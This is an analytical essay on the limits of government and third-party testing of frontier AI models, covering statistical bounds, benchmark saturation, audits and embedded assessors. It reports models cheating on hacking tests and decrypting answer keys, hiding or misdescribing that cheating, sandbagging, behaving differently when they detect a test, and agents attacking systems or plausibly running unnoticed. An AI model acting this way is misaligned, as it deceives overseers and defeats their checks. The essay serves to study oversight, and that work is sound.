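Officials usually want to hear that a model can't do something dangerous, which is much harder to establish than that it can. They may also want to know that the public will get the same model the testers saw, that the developer uses it safely internally, and that the company follows its own rules. No test of a copy of the model can establish those last three things.

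### That the model can do something dangerous

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, provided it didn't cheat, but models often do. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating had attempted it on hacking tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Searching the internet for a published solution is a common example.

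AISI checked 475 runs for each of five models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

| Model | Runs in which AISI detected attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7.8% |

Chance could move each figure by about three percentage points either way, so the gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and it suspects that the details of each developer's training matter a great deal.

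These are minimum figures, because AISI used an AI system to search the records and it may have missed some cases. Asking the models whether they had cheated would have been less reliable, because they did not consistently admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often left the cheating out of their written reasoning. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

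AISI's staff also review records by hand before publishing any measurement of a model's abilities. As far as AISI knows, cheating has not inflated any score it has published, though it can't know about cheating that everyone missed. The review is slow, since this one study produced 2,375 runs, and testers with a week of early access may not have time for it. AISI says cheating significantly affected a METR evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

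A model can also find the answer key to a test of knowledge. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model instead recognised the test and decrypted the stored answers, which is impressive but isn't the ability BrowseComp measures.

Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. Most other faults in testing have the opposite effect.

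### That the model can't do it

Suppose testers give a model 300 independent attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound by asking how high p could be before that chance fell below 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

The testers can therefore rule out a success rate above 1% with the usual level of confidence, but not a rate of 1%, which would produce about 10,000 successes in a million attempts. That many attempts is a lot for one criminal working by hand, but not for all of a popular model's users combined, or for someone running thousands of agents against a program on their own computers.

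| Failures in a row | Highest success rate the testers can't rule out | Successes that rate would produce in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Except in very small samples, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so making it ten times lower costs ten times as much. At $50 an attempt, about the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on an AISI cyber range, a bound of 1% would take 300 attempts and cost $15,000. A bound of one in a million would take 3 million attempts and cost $150 million, more than AISI's whole annual budget. Governments can therefore afford to show that a model rarely succeeds at a long hacking task, but not that it almost never does.

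The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they seldom are. Testers often reach a total like 300 by giving a model ten attempts at each of 30 tasks. OpenAI's o1 model solved some hacking tasks on nearly every attempt and failed all ten attempts at others. If a model that fails a task once will always fail it, the other nine attempts add no information. The testers then effectively have 30 results instead of 300, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. A fault in the testers' software would be worse, because it could cause all 300 failures.

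Test runs can also influence one another. In AISI's July incident, later agents used what an earlier agent had left behind, so their results depended partly on that agent's run.

A second assumption behind the 1% bound is that real attempts will resemble the testers'. They usually won't, because an attacker can choose a different task, word the request differently, add better tools and keep whatever works. The bound doesn't apply to methods that no tester tried. A thousand more failures with the same unhelpful instructions would tighten the bound without making the model any safer.

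Testers can make their tests more realistic, but the July incident showed the danger of doing so. AISI had given its agents open internet access because a human attacker would have it, and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. The institute is now building finer controls on what agents can reach, and monitoring that can stop an agent while it is acting. It hopes to keep the tests realistic, but some loss seems unavoidable, because preventing agents from reaching strangers removes access that a real attacker would have.

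Short access and weak elicitation (failing to draw out a model's best performance) also make a model look less capable than it is. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. If that reflects its true success rate, another tester making ten attempts would have had a 35% chance of seeing only failures. A tester with little time may make fewer attempts, which would raise that chance.

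### When models outgrow the tests

A test can show the upper limit of a model's ability only while the model still fails some of it. Once a model solves nearly everything, testers call the test "saturated", and the score shows only the minimum the model can do.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, ran into this problem in early 2026. METR times human experts on a large set of software tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops to half. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An official who needed to know whether the model could work alone for a day or for a week would have learned very little from that estimate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the task set contained few very long tasks, and that METR had often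 guessed how long those would take a person. A month later Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, suggested that METR's chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete.

Even when the estimates are precise, the same proportional increase in a time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A government that simply extrapolated the trend could be alarmed or reassured for the wrong reason.

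In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities a model needs for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. To try to catch up, METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, although METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

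Research ideas are harder to grade than programs, which a computer can check, because only experts can judge whether an idea is good, and experts disagree. METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends in how well models do such work. This is a problem for governments that want to test how well models can automate research, because much of research consists of this kind of judgement.

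Harder tests are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the website LessWrong, considers a set of 50 new tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. Timing two people on every task would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than $1 million before any model is tested. One million dollars is a tenth of the American testing centre's annual budget. According to Cotra, time horizons on software tasks doubled almost twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Even at that rate, the new tasks might not stay hard for long.

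### That the model isn't holding back

Everything so far assumes that the model performs as well as it can. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would make the statistics useless, because the model's failures would reveal nothing about its real success rate, however many times it failed.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of the institute's tests. According to a January 2026 summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but had no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously. That was reassuring about the models of 2025, but it can't show whether the much more capable models that followed sandbag spontaneously.

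In 2025, METR looked for sandbagging when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

Both methods have become less reliable. Reviewing a model's reasoning works only if that reasoning is honest, and OpenAI's chief scientist has since written that the company can rely on this method less. A checklist works only if the developer answers it accurately. Testers could also train a model further on the task to reveal abilities it was hiding, but few get the access they need.

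### That the model behaves the same outside the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently. Testers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it can affect whether a model is honest, whether it obeys its limits and how hard it tries. Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in March, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests. On 3 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its newer models could often tell when they were being tested.

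*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario it was given was probably fictional. Western governments can download that model and study it indefinitely, but more time doesn't by itself make a test more convincing.

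OpenAI's study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared models' decisions in safety tests with their decisions in similar situations in real use. The models were acting as agents on long tasks that included a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of the obvious fear that models behave well for testers and badly for everyone else.

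Hsu and Arnesen then tried to find out why. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and a true description had the opposite effect from a false one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the wrong purpose. For example, an agent might ignore a warning during a test because it thinks the testers are grading only whether it finishes the job, but heed the same warning when working for a customer.

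OpenAI benefits from the finding that its models behave better with customers than in tests, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the company's data. But the experiment with stated purposes is useful because it shows that what a model believes about a test can change the result, so a score could be too high or too low.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that found the more worrying pattern in an Anthropic model. An outside researcher gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and, in some runs, added a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and the researcher calls it very tentative.

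This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's result, since the added line told the model that it was being tested and why. If the figures are right, a tester whose scenario was as obviously a test would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate of taking shortcuts by a factor of almost five. The author also nearly missed some of the cheating, because Fable 5.2 described its solutions inaccurately but so convincingly that the program marking the runs at first seemed to be at fault.

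Testers with access to a model's inner workings, known as white-box access, can check more directly whether noticing a test changes the model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suppressed some of the internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on noticing them, although suppressing the patterns could also have disturbed the model in other ways. Few government testers could run this check, because it requires white-box access.

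Another remedy is to make the test resemble ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes one way to do this. In the simulation, models suspected a test about as often as they did in real use, unlike in traditional tests. The researchers also used the simulation to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the new rate better than the previous model's record did in 8 of 11 cases, and better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did in all four cases where the researchers could compare the two.

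Those numbers are small. Only a developer has the private conversations that show ordinary use, so OpenAI examined whether outsiders could use public ones instead. It took about 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, had five of its models write new final replies, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with its estimates from real use. The company cautioned that older conversations may not reveal current failures, because people now use AI differently. Governments could ask for recent private conversations, but then they would be reading what citizens had told a chatbot in confidence.

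### That the public gets the model the testers saw

A developer may give testers an early version of a model, as happened with o1 and Mythos Preview, or keep training the model after testing ends. A government that publishes a test result therefore needs some way to show that the result applies to the released version.

Cryptography offers a partial way to check that the model served to the public is the one that was tested. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one of a model's weights produces a completely different code. The testers could record the hash of the weights they tested, and an inspector could later recalculate it on the computers that serve the public. If the two codes matched, the weights would be the same.

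But the inspector has to know which file those computers are really running, because a dishonest developer could present the tested weights and use others. Some hardware can produce a signed record of the software it has loaded, which would make inspections easier, but the developer would have to use such hardware throughout and everyone would have to trust its manufacturer. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Compression changes the hash even if it barely changes the model's behaviour, so the testers would need to test the compressed version too.

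A matching hash would also leave much of the product unchecked. Filters, standing instructions and tools are separate from the weights, and a developer can change them in an afternoon. Hashing them too would be easy, but the hashes would then stop matching after every small improvement.

A cheaper, procedural check would have the developer sign a list of everything it has changed since the test, and have the testers repeat part of their work on the public product. The repeat test would catch a large change but could miss one that rarely shows. If an update made a model misbehave on one request in 1,000, testers who sent 100 random requests would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and 1,000 requests would raise that only to 63%. The signed list matters more than the repeat test for rare problems like this, so signing a false one would need to carry a serious penalty.

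Both methods show only whether the old results still apply after a later update, not whether the update is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal, warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that every finding come with a list of the conditions it depends on and expire automatically when those conditions change. For instance, a finding that a model's filters stop most requests for hacking help would expire when the developer replaced the filters.

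That would be more honest than citing a six-month-old test of a product that has changed every week since, but it would also create a lot of work. To limit this, the proposal calls for periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, investigations after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of the constant small changes.

### That the developer uses the model safely itself

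Testers with a copy of a model can measure what it is able to do, but they can't see which of the company's computers its agents may enter, who watches them, or what happens when someone reports a problem. A company can also use a model for months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during the company's own testing, so a perfect check on the day of release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

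METR has had the broadest outside view of how AI companies use their models internally. Between March and June 2026 it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run autonomously without people knowing. This is not a finding that any agent did so. METR could not have reached this conclusion from copies of the models alone, because whether agents could run unnoticed depends on how the companies monitor them.

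Even when a tester has good access, the public may not see the evidence. In the autumn, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and suggested that progress might be about twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Newsroom America. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

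That reason is believable and fits Anthropic's stated wish to slow the race, but a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing would give the same one. METR could share its main conclusions freely and describe which important evidence was missing, so readers at least know what they are taking on trust. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

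### That the company follows its own rules

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Checking whether a company has kept to its framework is hard because many frameworks are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

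One reason for the scores is that companies promised to take important steps "as appropriate", or said that they "may consider" pausing development. An auditor can't catch a company breaking a promise that vague. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured their risk relative to competitors', which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together without any company breaking its own rules. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

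Stelling and colleagues judged documents, and a company might behave better or worse than its framework suggests. Some of the criteria may also suit a nuclear plant better than a software company. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the low scores aren't simply the result of impossible standards.

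Vague wording also weakens the law. California can fine a large developer for violating the developer's own framework, but it is still unclear what would legally count as a violation. Companies need to write rules specific enough for auditors to tell whether they have been broken.

### Auditing the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent auditors examine an AI company as a whole, not only its models. They would use confidential records and staff interviews to assess its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much the auditors checked and how much they took on trust.

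Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation. The proposal recommends that the leading developers reach that level soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

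Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so for now no audit can rule out that a developer has fooled its auditors. The levels would still be useful because they would stop a company from presenting a light check as a thorough one. Six American companies have promised to hire an auditor or evaluator by 31 December, and a stated level would show outsiders what kind of audit each company had bought.

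Auditors have a conflict of interest when the company they examine also pays them. The proposal would make them disclose financial ties, require standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry. It also recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors," modeled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

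This would take many experts, and few people can both examine a frontier model and keep its secrets. The proposal warns that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise if the field grew too quickly. Its contributors include staff from METR and Apollo Research, which already assess AI companies and might benefit from more auditing, though the contributors' candour about the top two levels counts in their favour.

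### Placing assessors inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) argues that independent evaluators should instead have access similar to an employee's, usually while working in the developer's offices. Governments already station inspectors in nuclear plants, banks and meat-processing plants.

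In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. That result is encouraging for this kind of testing. But working on site did not give METR and Redwood Research everything they needed when they investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

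Sam Altman has followed Dario Amodei in promising evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have expressed general support. Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to cover at least how the company monitors its agents, what the agents are allowed to do, and whether the models remain aligned throughout training and use. They also want continuous access and a detailed public report at least every quarter.

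Outside assessment carries risks for the developer. An assessor may see trade secrets by accident, uncover something that leads to a lawsuit, or take up researchers' time. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors, keeping them away from unrelated projects, limiting what they may take off site and making them wait before joining a competitor. But too much supervision would defeat the purpose, because an assessor who can look only where the company allows will mostly find what the company expected.

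Publication is probably the hardest part to get right. Under the proposal, the company could remove only sensitive information, and the assessors would state whether the missing material mattered to their conclusions. METR followed almost the same procedure in its autumn study of Anthropic, and readers still couldn't see most of the best evidence. One solution would be to show the complete report to a government body that can keep it confidential. The proposal already recommends going to the government as a last resort, if a serious problem remains after the company's board has had a chance to deal with it.

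Embedded assessors would be most useful for checking how a company uses its models internally and whether it follows its own rules. They could also check whether the released model is the one that testers examined. Their tests would still have the same statistical limits, because 300 failed attempts are equally strong evidence wherever the tests are run.

### What present access can establish

The last column describes the access that government testers and other outsiders usually have, mostly by the developer's consent.

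| Claim | Evidence needed | Does present access supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | One success, with a record showing that the model did not cheat | Usually, if testers have time to check the record |
| The model can't do it | Very many independent and realistic attempts, with the best available elicitation | No. Testers can only put a limit on its success under the conditions they tried |
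| The model isn't holding back | Honest reasoning records, further training on the task and study of its inner workings | Partly. Testers sometimes see the reasoning but seldom get the rest |
| The model behaves the same in ordinary use | A comparison of its behaviour in tests and in real use | Rarely. Developers hold the data on real use |
| The released model is the tested one | Matching hashes from the computers in use, and a record of changes to filters, instructions and tools | No. Outsiders generally rely on the developer's word |
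| Later updates are safe | New tests after each important change | Sometimes, when the developer invites testers back |
| Internal use is safe | Access to agents' permissions, monitoring systems, incident records and staff | Only in a few reviews, mostly by METR |
| The company follows its own rules | Specific rules, and auditors who can see internal records and publish what they find | Not yet. Many rules are too vague to check |
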